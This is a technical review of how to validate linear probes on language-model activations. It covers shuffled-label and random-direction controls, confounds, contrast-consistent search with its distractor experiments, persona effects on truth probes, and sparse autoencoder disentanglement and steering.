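In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84, the origin controls 0.62 and the within-position controls 0.55. Position was thus fairly easy to decode, but it accounted for little of the real probes' score. On other tasks, the within-position controls averaged 0.518, compared with about 0.66 for the real probes. The study left the origin control out of these transfer results because random position labels in one task have no relation to those in another. The same problem arises with truth and sentiment, since a random label for "Paris" has no counterpart in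 a film review.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on pairs of generated texts with matching sentence structure. When they randomised either the labels or the input tokens, accuracy dropped to about 50% in all seven models. They then reduced the activations to a few principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, so that the probe had fewer weights to memorise with. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe reached 91% accuracy with all 4,096 weights, 80% with 80 weights and 74% with 20.

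Compressing the activations limits memorisation more directly than shuffling does, but it doesn't show what score to expect by chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about its own compression method, which projects each activation onto 64 random directions. The projection keeps some of the original information, so a good score afterwards doesn't indicate a faulty probe.

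### The range of transfer scores expected by chance

A truth probe that scores 0.60 on sentiment may have found a real relation. Or it may be that almost any direction fitted to those statements would land about as far from 0.5. The following procedure is a construction that adapts shuffled labels to a pair of concepts:

1. Shuffle the true/false labels of the training statements.
2. Fit a probe to the shuffled labels, with the same layer and method as the real truth probe.
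3. Score it on the reviews, using their real sentiment labels.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how many shuffled probes land at least as far from 0.5 as the real probe, on either side.

The shuffle should preserve the structure of the real labels. If all the statements about a person or from a template share a label, each person or template should get one random label. Shuffling the labels of 1,000 statements about 50 people one by one would treat the statements as 1,000 independent examples, which can make the chance range look too narrow. If every city appears in one true and one false statement, the two labels should be swapped at random within each pair. *SteerCheck* (2026) does the equivalent for steering directions by flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging.

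How wide is the range? Take a sentiment difference of length 2 with noise of variance 1, as in the worked example, and suppose that a shuffled probe is equally likely to point anywhere among k directions. Its d on sentiment is then 2 cos θ, where θ is a random angle, and 95% of the AUROC scores fall within these limits:

| Number of directions k | 95% of chance transfer scores |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
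| 100 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

Collecting more statements doesn't narrow the range of scores, because it only shortens the difference between the two shuffled means, and AUROC doesn't depend on the length of a probe direction. Collecting more reviews only reduces the sampling error in each score.

The small values of k are realistic. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the participation ratio of activations, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions, the ratio equals k. At the last token of the prompt, where chat models compute whether to refuse a request, the ratio was between 9 and 15 in four models whose activations have thousands of entries. If truth and sentiment probes used activations from such a position, even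 a transfer score of 0.75 could be due to chance.

Choosing the best layer widens the range further. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged an AUROC of 0.488 across all layers, but the best layer for one model and style reached 0.622. A researcher who reports the best score from 30 layers should compare it with the best shuffled-label score from the same layers.

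Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used shuffled labels in this way for transfer between mathematics and film trivia. Lu tested the difference between two transfer scores, one for a direction fitted to the model's judgement of its own answers and one for a direction fitted to their actual correctness. From mathematics to film in Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.60, while 95% of 100 shuffles gave differences between −0.12 and 0.15. The observed difference was outside the chance range in all eight combinations of model and transfer direction. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so the reported 0.010 is the lowest value the test could give and does not show how extreme the results were.

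### Random directions as a second comparison

Drawing directions at random takes less compute than fitting them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scored random directions on a test of whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use, and their AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models. The average was bound to be 0.5, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their scores add up to 1, so only the spread is informative. The study reports a narrow spread, but it drew directions evenly from the whole activation space, whereas fitted probes tend to follow the directions in which activations vary.

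In Lu's results for transfer from mathematics to film, the chance range from shuffled labels was 1.8 to 2.1 times as wide as the range from random directions in all four models. For transfer from film to mathematics, the shuffled-label range was wider in three models and narrower in one.

Random directions resemble fitted probes more closely when they are drawn to match the activation covariance C, and for difference of means the match is nearly exact. With n statements in each class, the difference between two randomly chosen class means averages zero and has covariance of about (2/n)C. AUROC doesn't depend on a direction's length, so drawing directions from a Gaussian with covariance C gives almost the same chance range as shuffling labels across individual statements. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the same difference by the inverse covariance, which gives a covariance proportional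 to C⁻¹. Its shuffled probes therefore tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary least, so covariance-matched directions are the wrong comparison for it.

Random-direction controls also fail when a few entries dominate the variance. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single entry accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random directions drawn from such a covariance are nearly parallel, with a 95th-percentile absolute cosine of up to 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama. If the dominant entry separated favourable from unfavourable reviews with an AUROC of 0.7, most random directions would score close to 0.7 or 0.3. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation before fitting probes or drawing directions fixes this. It raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama.

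When shuffled-label and random-direction controls disagree, shuffled labels deserve more trust because they go through the same fitting procedure as the real probe. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) used an intervention experiment to test whether a model's explanation of its answer makes use of a misleading hint in the prompt. A direction fitted to the hint had a clearly larger effect than covariance-matched random directions. But directions fitted to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it did not depend on which hint the model had received.

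### Confounds pass these tests

A control task exposes memorisation, but it doesn't expose a confound, which is a real regularity that also holds on held-out texts. If 90% of the true statements are positive in tone, a probe can predict their labels from tone without memorising anything. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both tone and truth, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels fails and the confounded probe looks selective. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

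The medical study makes the same mistake when it concludes from its shuffled labels that its probes detect correctness rather than spurious structure. Abdelwahab and colleagues are more careful and acknowledge that subtle patterns in their texts may still reveal the label. One of their own results makes this a serious possibility. They could detect ambition with 87% accuracy by averaging the word vectors from before the first layer, where no word has yet been combined with its context. Much of the label could therefore be predicted from word choice alone, which random labels could not have revealed. For this reason, *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends two controls, a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the texts.

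Lu's study shows a confound that shuffling the labels would not have exposed. Models usually rate their correct answers as correct, so a probe for correctness may be detecting the model's rating instead. Lu trained difference-of-means probes on correctness labels alone and tested them on cases where correctness and the model's rating differ. In all eight transfers, the probes tended to rank wrong answers that the model rated correct above correct answers that it rated wrong, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.87.

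When a confound is known, a researcher could improve on ordinary shuffling by adapting the within-position control. The truth labels would be shuffled only among statements with the same tone, so that 90% of the "true" ones are still positive. In the worked example with orthogonal directions and confounded data, the real truth probe scored 0.81 on sentiment. Probes trained on labels shuffled within tone score about 0.87, so the confound is more than enough to explain the transfer. Ordinary shuffling would miss this, because its scores centre on 0.5 and make 0.81 look high.

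Shuffling labels within tone can't show that the truth and sentiment directions are independent. If the directions overlap with a cosine of 0.5 and the training data are just as confounded, the real labels give 0.88 and the shuffled labels give 0.90. The confound masks the overlap, so the researcher has to balance the statements to find it.

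## Truth and sentiment in film-review experiments

Several studies of truth probes use film reviews, and their results are easy to misread as results about sentiment. They usually show the model a review followed by a statement about its tone, and that statement can be true or false whatever the tone is:

| Review | Statement after the review | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The sentiment of this example is positive | Yes |
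| Favourable | The sentiment of this example is negative | No |
| Unfavourable | The sentiment of this example is positive | No |
| Unfavourable | The sentiment of this example is negative | Yes |

A probe trained on the last column learns to recognise correct answers. If every review appears once with each statement, correctness is uncorrelated with the review's tone, so a perfect detector of tone would get only half of the last column right, as would a detector for the word "positive". A truth probe that works on film reviews may therefore have no overlap with a sentiment probe.

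### Moving truth probes to questions about sentiment

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) tested how well probes transfer between 18 datasets in Llama-2-13b-chat. Two of the datasets had questions about sentiment, one using IMDb film reviews and the other Amazon product reviews. Others had questions about the topic of a news article or encyclopedia entry, common sense, or school science, and five contained simple factual statements from Marks and Tegmark. The study trained about 1,500 probes on 400 questions each, using eight fitting methods at each of ten layers. It then tested every probe on up to 2,000 new questions from each dataset.

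The labels always marked whether an answer was correct. For the film reviews, the study compared the probe's scores for two possible answers to the same question and counted a success when the correct answer scored higher. Because both texts contain the same review, this comparison cancels most of what the probe detects in the review. If a probe added five points to every favourable review, its result would not change. The study therefore tests whether truth probes work on a new subject, but it could miss a truth probe that also responds strongly to sentiment.

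The results on that narrower question were fairly good. They were measured by recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy divided by the best accuracy of any probe trained on the test dataset itself, capped at 100%. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best, a difference-of-means probe at layer 21 trained on the topics of encyclopedia entries, recovered 92.8% on average.

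These percentages overstate how well the probes transfer, because guessing also recovers much of the best direct probe's accuracy. Suppose the best direct probe gets 95% of a dataset right. Guessing gets 50% right, which counts as recovering 53%. A probe that recovers 80% gets 76% right, which is only 58% of the possible improvement over guessing. On a hard dataset where the best direct probe gets 62% right, guessing alone recovers 81%. When the study came out, a reader asked about this problem, and the author replied that the reference accuracies looked sensible. The report gives only one of them, 99.3% for statements that join two claims about cities.

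Differences between datasets suggest that the probes had partly learned the prompt format. When the study grouped datasets by how well probes transferred between them, the groups matched the datasets' three source papers, each of which had its own style of prompt. One paper's prompts end with "The probability of the answer being plausible is", so the last token comes well after the answer. The study suggests that probes trained on the other prompts had adapted to the token that settles whether the text is true. Linear discriminant analysis did better than other methods on the dataset it was trained on and worse on other datasets, which fits the tilt in the worked example.

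The study also checked whether the probes only detect likely text. It scored them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong answers include common misconceptions, and concluded that 94.6% of the probes above the 80% mark detect more than likelihood. Many of them still did worse than prompting the model for a calibrated answer.

### Contrast pairs and a method without labels

Many of the datasets in that study come from a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, who wanted to find out what a model knows without relying on human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that are identical except for the answer at the end, such as a review followed by "positive" and the same review followed by "negative".

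The most obvious difference between the two texts is the final word. To remove it, CCS takes all the texts that end in "positive", subtracts their mean activation from each and divides by their standard deviation, and then does the same for the texts that end in "negative". It then trains a linear probe whose output p is a probability, as in logistic regression. The probe has to minimise this loss, summed over all pairs:

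loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Here x⁺ is the text with the answer "positive" and x⁻ the text with "negative". The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its opposite. The second term penalises uncertain outputs, so 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The loss does not refer to truth, and a consistent probe that classifies every false answer as true has about the same loss as one that classifies every answer correctly. Burns and colleagues used labels at the end to decide which of the probe's two outputs meant "true". To classify a question, they averaged p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and chose "positive" as the answer if the result was above 0.5. On reviews, the method therefore classifies sentiment by estimating whether each of two statements is correct.

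In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss cannot single out knowledge, because a probe can minimize it by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe could classify reviews by whether they mention a dog, outputting 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when they do and the reverse when they don't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

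The proof doesn't establish whether a linear probe can compute this output from real activations, or whether training would find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to find out.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Their main experiments used IMDb reviews and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They trained CCS 50 times from different random starting weights. For comparison, they applied two standard methods to the differences between the paired activations: taking the first principal component, and dividing the differences into two clusters.

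In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods had classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy on sentiment to chance, 50%. The principal component and the clusters separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, a substantial number of them with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression trained on sentiment labels still worked, though the paper reports its accuracy only on the training data. So the activations still carried information about sentiment, but the random word was more prominent.

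The second experiment was more realistic. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review's sentiment. In a version of Google's T5 model trained to follow instructions, a single mention of her opinion did not produce this pattern, but repeating it several times did.

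The probes may have found the model's representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that they may instead detect whether the word in Alice's sentence matches the word at the end of the prompt, which is a simpler explanation. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

In a third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of an encyclopedia entry. Alice never stated an opinion about the entry in question, but the examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new entries about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer, while the rest predicted the correct one. The other two methods stayed accurate.

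CCS and the principal component agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. The principal component does not use consistency, so the consistency term probably contributes little to CCS's successes, which seem to come mostly from the contrast pairs.

### Why subtracting the mean leaves the distractor in place

The banana experiment is puzzling because both texts in a pair end with the same random word, so the difference between their activations should not contain that word. The difference can contain it only if the model represents a combination of the word and the answer.

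This combination is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. A linear probe cannot compute it from two separate features. If the four combinations of two yes/no features are the corners of a square, exclusive-or groups opposite corners together, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. A linear probe can therefore read exclusive-or only if the model represents it along a third direction. Correctness in the film-review table follows this pattern, because an answer is wrong when either the review or the answer is positive, but not both.

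The algebra is easiest with +1 and −1. Let a be the answer (+1 for "positive"), s the review's tone and b the random word (+1 for "Banana"). The product as is +1 for correct answers, and ab is a meaningless combination of answer and word. Suppose the model represents as along a vector u and ab along a vector v. Subtracting the mean for each answer removes a. Subtracting one text of the pair from the other removes s and b, which are the same in both. What remains is

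difference = 2su + 2bv

If v is longer than u, the differences vary more with the random word than with the tone, so a method based on the largest variation detects the word. The same is true of Alice's opinion, where b stands for what she thinks.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, give a similar explanation and use it to design a remedy. They average the two activations in each pair, sort the averages into clusters, and subtract the means within each cluster separately. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" prompts, its "positive" texts all have the same value of ab, so the subtraction removes v and leaves u. Their accuracies on sentiment, for the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, were:

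| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with clusters | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| First principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| First principal component with clusters | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The remedy recovers much of the lost accuracy in three of the four comparisons. It also carries a risk, particularly for reviews, because the average of a pair still contains the review's tone. If the clusters separated favourable from unfavourable reviews, the "positive" texts in each cluster would be all correct or all incorrect, and the subtraction would remove correctness as well. Laurito and colleagues assume that the averages contain nothing related to knowledge. They say this seems to hold in practice and may need further investigation.

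Their baseline results partly confirm the earlier experiments. Random words again reduced CCS to chance accuracy. Alice's stated opinion also lowered its accuracy in Mistral-7B, but few of the probes had learned her opinion, since a probe can be at chance on sentiment without having learned what Alice thinks. Across the models, the effect of her opinion was weaker than in the 2023 study.

The experiment with Alice's unstated opinion did not replicate. In Mistral-7B, most CCS probes chose the right topic even for companies, and none predicted Alice's answers consistently. The first principal component was 100% accurate on companies. Laurito and colleagues think the most likely reason is that Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B. In the original experiment, the result appeared in Chinchilla only with CCS, and it did not appear in the instruction-trained T5 model.

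The models' own answers did follow Alice. When the prompt showed her avoiding companies, accuracy on company entries fell from 96% to 39% in Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% in Llama-3-8B. So the probes in Mistral-7B still found the correct topic where the model usually answered incorrectly. CCS was supposed to deliver this result, but here it depended on Alice's habit being less prominent in the activations than the correct choice.

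### When a constant feature changes

Samuel Marks, a co-author of the cities study, at first doubted that models represent meaningless combinations like "Banana" with "positive". To test this, Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained "not", and ran them through Llama-2-13B. A linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether an input contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not" (the exclusive-or of the two features), although the model has no obvious use for this information. The same was true of every other pair of features Marks tried.

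This led Marks to an argument that applies to all linear probes, including those trained with labels. Suppose we train a truth probe only on statements with a negative tone. In that training set, truth and the exclusive-or of truth and tone carry the same information, so the probe can use either. If the model represents both equally strongly, the probe gives them equal weight. On statements with a positive tone, one contribution changes sign and cancels the other, so the probe's accuracy drops to chance. This happens even though tone didn't correlate with truth in the training data, since it never varied.

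Rohin Shah, a co-author of the banana experiments, had predicted that models would represent such combinations in that setting. Shah replied that ordinary features are usually much stronger than combinations, so a probe trained in the usual way relies mainly on the ordinary feature. CCS is an exception because its first step removes the strongest feature, the answer, by design and leaves the combinations behind.

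How weak do the combinations have to be? The constructed model from the worked example gives an idea. Let the difference between true and false have length 2 and the noise variance 1, as before, and add a combination of truth and tone at a right angle to truth. A difference-of-means probe trained on statements with one tone then scores as follows:

| Strength of the combination relative to truth | AUROC on truth, same tone | AUROC on truth, opposite tone |
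|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The drop in the score depends on the square of the combined feature's strength relative to truth. A combined feature a quarter as strong as truth hardly matters, which supports Shah, but one that is half as strong would lower the score noticeably. Statements with a single tone were good training data for a truth probe in the worked example, but using them is only safe if combined features are weak. Balancing all four combinations of truth and tone protects a difference-of-means probe whether the combined feature is weak or strong, because the feature then averages to zero among both the true and the false statements.

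Marks's own data favour Shah's view, at least for the features tested. The presence of "not" and the name lined up with the first and third principal components of the activations, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth component onwards. Truth probes trained on statements that began with "Alice:" also worked on those that began with "Bob:". In another researcher's early results from a different model, probes detected a name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews with over 90% accuracy each, but their exclusive-or with at most 75%.

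It is still unclear why models represent the combinations. Shah suggested that they are useful because a later layer can compute any yes/no function of two features as a weighted sum of the features and their exclusive-or. Marks thought it more likely that a probe adds up weak signals from many features that the model computes for other reasons.

### Truth and sentiment probes in the same model

In August 2026, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* trained difference-of-means probes for truth and sentiment in each of two small models. The sentiment probe was trained on film-review sentences labelled favourable or unfavourable, so unlike the probes for correct answers, it is a sentiment probe in the ordinary sense. The truth probe was trained on true and false statements from several sources, including city locations and Spanish translations. In Gemma-2-2B, the sentiment probe reached 80.1% accuracy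 at layer 21 and the truth probe 88.2% at layer 14. In Llama-3.2-1B, the sentiment probe reached only 63.0% and the truth probe 55.2%, too low to conclude much about either concept.

The study then replaced the MLPs with an approximation made of many sparse features, each active on relatively few texts, and calculated how much each feature contributed to each probe's score. For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was almost equally active on favourable and unfavourable ones. The study concludes that this feature marks the style of film reviews and has little to do with whether a review is favourable. Another feature responded to positive superlatives, but also to the same words in proper names.

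A feature that is equally active on positive and negative reviews can't help a probe tell them apart, but it could still affect transfer. If the true statements in a test set read more like film criticism than the false ones, the sentiment probe would separate them for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

There are two reasons to be careful with this finding. The study's toxicity analysis describes the same feature as responding to expletives and slurs, so "film-review style" is at best an incomplete description. Also, which of the study's features were present explained little of the variation in the sentiment probe's scores, at most 23% at any layer and 8% at layer 21.

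The study also reports that its concept directions are nearly perpendicular, with a maximum cosine of 0.069. It presents this as a property of the model, but it measured the cosines after Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each direction whatever it shares with the earlier ones. This procedure turns the second of the worked example's overlapping directions, (2, 0) and (1, 1.73), into (0, 1.73), which reduces their cosine from 0.5 to 0. It would make any set of distinct directions nearly perpendicular, so the 0.069 is not evidence that truth and sentiment are independent. The study traced the features using the original directions, so those results do not depend on the orthogonalisation.

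No study in this section reports transfer scores between truth and sentiment in both directions, although the August study had both probes and both datasets.

The review questions from the contrast-pair studies would allow an even sharper test. A researcher could train a truth probe on factual statements, then score it on the review texts against three sets of labels: the correctness of the answer, the tone of the review and the final word. These labels are uncorrelated when every review appears with both answers and half the reviews are favourable. A high score for correctness and 0.5 for tone would be good evidence that the probe distinguishes truth from sentiment, at least on film reviews. A high score for tone would show overlap that the 2024 study's comparison of paired answers could not detect.

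### Whether a truth probe follows an adopted viewpoint

Alice's opinion was part of the text, and the probes in those experiments were trained without labels. In *Persona Perspectives* (November 2026), Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee tested what happens to probes trained with labels when the model itself takes on a viewpoint. They trained truth probes on uncontroversial claims from Wikipedia articles and minimally edited false versions of them, and morality probes on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions. They trained both kinds without a system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. They then instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, and applied the same probes.

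The three kinds of truth probe remained accurate on ordinary statements when the model was given a persona. Their accuracies were between 94% and 99% without a persona, and the only notable drop was from 97% to 88%, for one of them under the conservative persona. Personas had a larger effect on contested statements. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the logistic-regression probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona and 98% under the liberal one. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for all three kinds of probe. The morality probes shifted even more on actions that conservatives tend to approve of. Their median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

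The probe directions were identical in every condition, so the scores must have changed because the activations did. The model may represent the claim as true from the adopted point of view. Alternatively, because the probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies, they may be detecting whether the model is about to agree. The scores do resemble the model's behaviour. Many conservative claims still scored as untrue under the conservative persona, and the model rarely took some conservative positions, such as denying climate change, even when instructed to respond as a conservative.

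The personas also changed how concepts were related. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words on two axes, from bad to good and from conservative to liberal. Without a system prompt, the two positions were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), while words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" under the conservative persona (0.79).

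These changes were somewhat related to the model's behaviour. The researchers steered the model along one axis and measured how its ratings changed on another. The angles between axes under the current persona predicted these side effects better than the angles under the opposite persona did. For the conservative persona, the side effects had a correlation of 0.74 with the predictions from its own angles and 0.57 with those from the opposite persona's angles.

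Sentiment probes measure something close to good versus bad, so the overlap between truth and sentiment may also depend on the prompt. A transfer matrix measured without a persona could change once the model adopts one, especially for opinions and contested claims.

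## Sentences with known sentiment, subject, voice and tense

Film reviews come with sentiment labels, but a researcher who collects them has little control over what else varies with sentiment. Aaron Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem in *From Isolation to Entanglement* by generating their own sentences. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that fills sentence templates with phrases from word lists, and used it to produce more than 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Every sentence has a known subject (science, news, fantasy or other), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative), voice (active or passive) and tense (present or past). Three examples:

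| Sentence | Subject | Sentiment | Voice | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings. | Science | Positive | Active | Present |
| The event was explained in the recent report. | News | Neutral | Passive | Past |
| Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land. | Fantasy | Negative | Active | Past |

The researchers could also make two values occur together as often as they liked by choosing which sentences to include. In the main experiments, they raised the correlation between science and positive sentiment in steps from 0 to 1. If each label split the sentences in half, a correlation of 0.5 would mean the two labels agree in 75% of sentences, and a correlation of 0.9 would mean they agree in 95%.

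The correlations were only in the sentences the researchers used to train their probes and other tools. The language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and the larger Gemma-2-2B, stayed the same, and the test sentences had no built-in correlations. So if a probe does worse on the test sentences as the correlation rises, the cause is its training data.

### What a clean probe should score

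Mueller and colleagues trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each value, such as one that distinguishes "science" from all other subjects. A clean probe should score high on its own value, at chance on other concepts and below chance on rival values of the same concept.

The last part is easiest to see for voice. Every sentence is either active or passive, so a perfect probe for "active" gives the wrong answer every time when scored against the label "passive". With more than two values, the expected score is nearer to chance. Suppose half the test sentences are about news, and the other half are divided equally between science, fantasy and other subjects. Scored against the label "news", a perfect science probe wrongly rejects all the news sentences and wrongly accepts all the science ones. It is right only about fantasy and other subjects, which make up a third of the test set.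 The same reasoning gives the other expected scores for test sets in which half the sentences have the tested value:

| Perfect probe for | Scored against | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Active voice | Passive voice | 0% |
| Positive sentiment | Negative sentiment | 25% |
| Science | News | 33% |
| Science | Past tense | 50% |

AUROC can behave differently because it uses the whole ranking. If the probe for positive sentiment scores every neutral sentence above all the negative ones and below all the positive ones, its AUROC for the label "neutral" is exactly 0.5, even though it orders the three values perfectly. Its accuracy for that label would be 25%, which at least indicates that the two labels are related.

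In the appendix, the researchers show the accuracy of every probe on every value. In the middle layers of both models, the probes were near-perfect on their own values and at chance on other concepts. They also trained a second set of probes on the final layer, each of which chooses among all the values of one concept. Their accuracy was high on their own concept, below chance on rival values and at chance on the other concepts.

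These tables show that a linear probe can read each concept separately, which is what the researchers wanted to check. They are much weaker evidence that the model's representations of the concepts don't overlap. When a science probe classifies nearly every sentence correctly, its predictions are almost identical to the science labels. Those labels are unrelated to tense in the test sentences, so the predictions are too, and the probe's accuracy on tense has to be about 50% whatever the angle between the two concepts' directions in the model.

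AUROC could reveal an overlap that accuracy misses. For example, a probe might score every science sentence above every other sentence, but also score past-tense sentences above present-tense ones within both groups. With four equally common subjects, its AUROC on tense would be 0.81, while its accuracy on tense would still be 50%. The tilt of logistic regression could still hide the overlap, even when measured by AUROC.

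A stricter approach is to train a new classifier for the other concept. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) calls two concepts disentangled when the subspace for one has high purity and low interference. Purity is high if the subspace contains no information about the other concept, so a new classifier trained on the subspace alone does no better than guessing the most common label. Interference is low if the other concept remains readable after the subspace is removed. A new classifier that used the score of the imaginary science probe above to predict tense would easily beat guessing, because it could set a separate threshold within each of the two groups.

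### Training on correlated concepts

Mueller and colleagues used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) to measure how well a probe performs after training on correlated data. For each value of a concept, they calculated the correlation between the probe's score and the correct label over the uncorrelated test sentences. They averaged these correlations within each concept, then across the four concepts. A perfect classifier can have an MCC below 1 because its scores vary among sentences with the same label.

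The probes' MCC stayed fairly constant until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached about 0.5, and then declined. When the researchers correlated past tense with passive voice instead, performance did not drop sharply until the correlation reached 0.9. The level at which correlation starts to reduce performance therefore seems to depend on the pair of concepts.

Logistic regression probably helped. In the worked example's model with orthogonal directions of equal strength, a difference-of-means probe has no range of correlations over which it is safe. Its correlation with its own label is multiplied by

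1/√(1 + r²)

where r is the correlation between the two labels in training. That is a loss of 11% at r = 0.5, 26% at 0.9 and 29% at 1. Logistic regression can do better as long as some training sentences break the pattern, for instance negative sentences about science, because a probe that relied on sentiment would get those wrong.

At a correlation of 1 there are no counterexamples, and no method can tell the two concepts apart without further assumptions. In theory a couple of counterexamples are enough to separate them, but most methods in the study got worse well before the correlation reached 1. Mueller and colleagues recommend looking for likely correlates of a concept before trusting a representation of it.

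### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to find a model's concepts without them. It turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. The simplest version computes

features = ReLU(W₁ · activation + b₁)

rebuilt activation = W₂ · features + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total size of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one text, and the hope is that each remaining feature stands for a single concept. Every feature has its own direction in activation space, a column of W₂, which a researcher can add to an activation to steer the model.

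The method is meant to address the fact that a single neuron often reacts to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes one possible cause, called superposition, in which a model may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction rather than its own neuron. The method uses a list with more features than the activation has dimensions, so the list has room for all of these concepts.

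Mueller and colleagues compared several autoencoder designs, which they trained on the generated sentences. They also tested existing autoencoders that others had trained on large collections of ordinary text. One design, the top-K autoencoder, keeps only the K largest features for each text; here K was 128. Another, the sparse shift autoencoder, is trained to explain the difference between two sentences' activations with as few changed features as possible.

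Probes identified the concepts substantially better than any autoencoder, which is unsurprising because they were trained on the labels. Among the methods without labels, sparse shift autoencoders did best, and their scores did not fall much until the correlation reached 1, as the theory behind them predicts. The autoencoders trained on ordinary text did about as well as the best ones trained on generated sentences, except for past tense in Gemma-2-2B, where they did far better.

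The researchers then measured separation in more detail:

- Disentanglement is high if each feature helps to predict only one concept.
- Completeness is high if each concept needs only one feature.

All the designs had high disentanglement and low completeness. A concept such as positive sentiment was typically spread over many features, most of which were useful only for that concept. Probes limited to a set number of features improved until the limit reached about ten, but with the simplest autoencoders they were still improving at 50.

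There is reason to discount the high disentanglement scores, because they could come partly from the number of features. Joshi, who worked on both papers, tested such measures with Saulus and colleagues on artificial representations with known structure (*Who Guards the Guardians?*, 2026). The disentanglement score of a deliberately mixed-up representation rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per concept to about 0.80 with ten. The Top-K autoencoders for Pythia-70M had more than 5,000 features for four concepts, judging by the share that was active.

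The MCC results are more reliable. Joshi and colleagues showed that MCC approaches 1 for a representation that mixes concepts together when the concepts in the test data are strongly correlated, and that it can reach 0.83 on pure noise when there are half as many features as samples. Mueller and colleagues used test sentences with uncorrelated concepts, and they chose the best feature on the training sentences before scoring it on the test sentences. A feature that matched a label by chance in training would probably not match it again in testing.

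### Steering one concept and measuring the others

The results so far only describe how features and probe scores vary with the text. To test whether the concepts could be changed separately, Mueller and colleagues steered the models. For each value they chose one feature, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They then used the final-layer probes to measure how far the log-odds of every value had moved.

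Steering the feature for a value raised that value, as intended. It also moved many unrelated values, and did so for every type of autoencoder tested. The researchers summarised these effects with two ratios. Let E(i, j) be the size of the change in the log-probability of value j when they steer the feature for value i. Then

steering selectivity of i = E(i, i) / Σ E(i, j)

steering independence of i = E(i, i) / Σ E(j, i)

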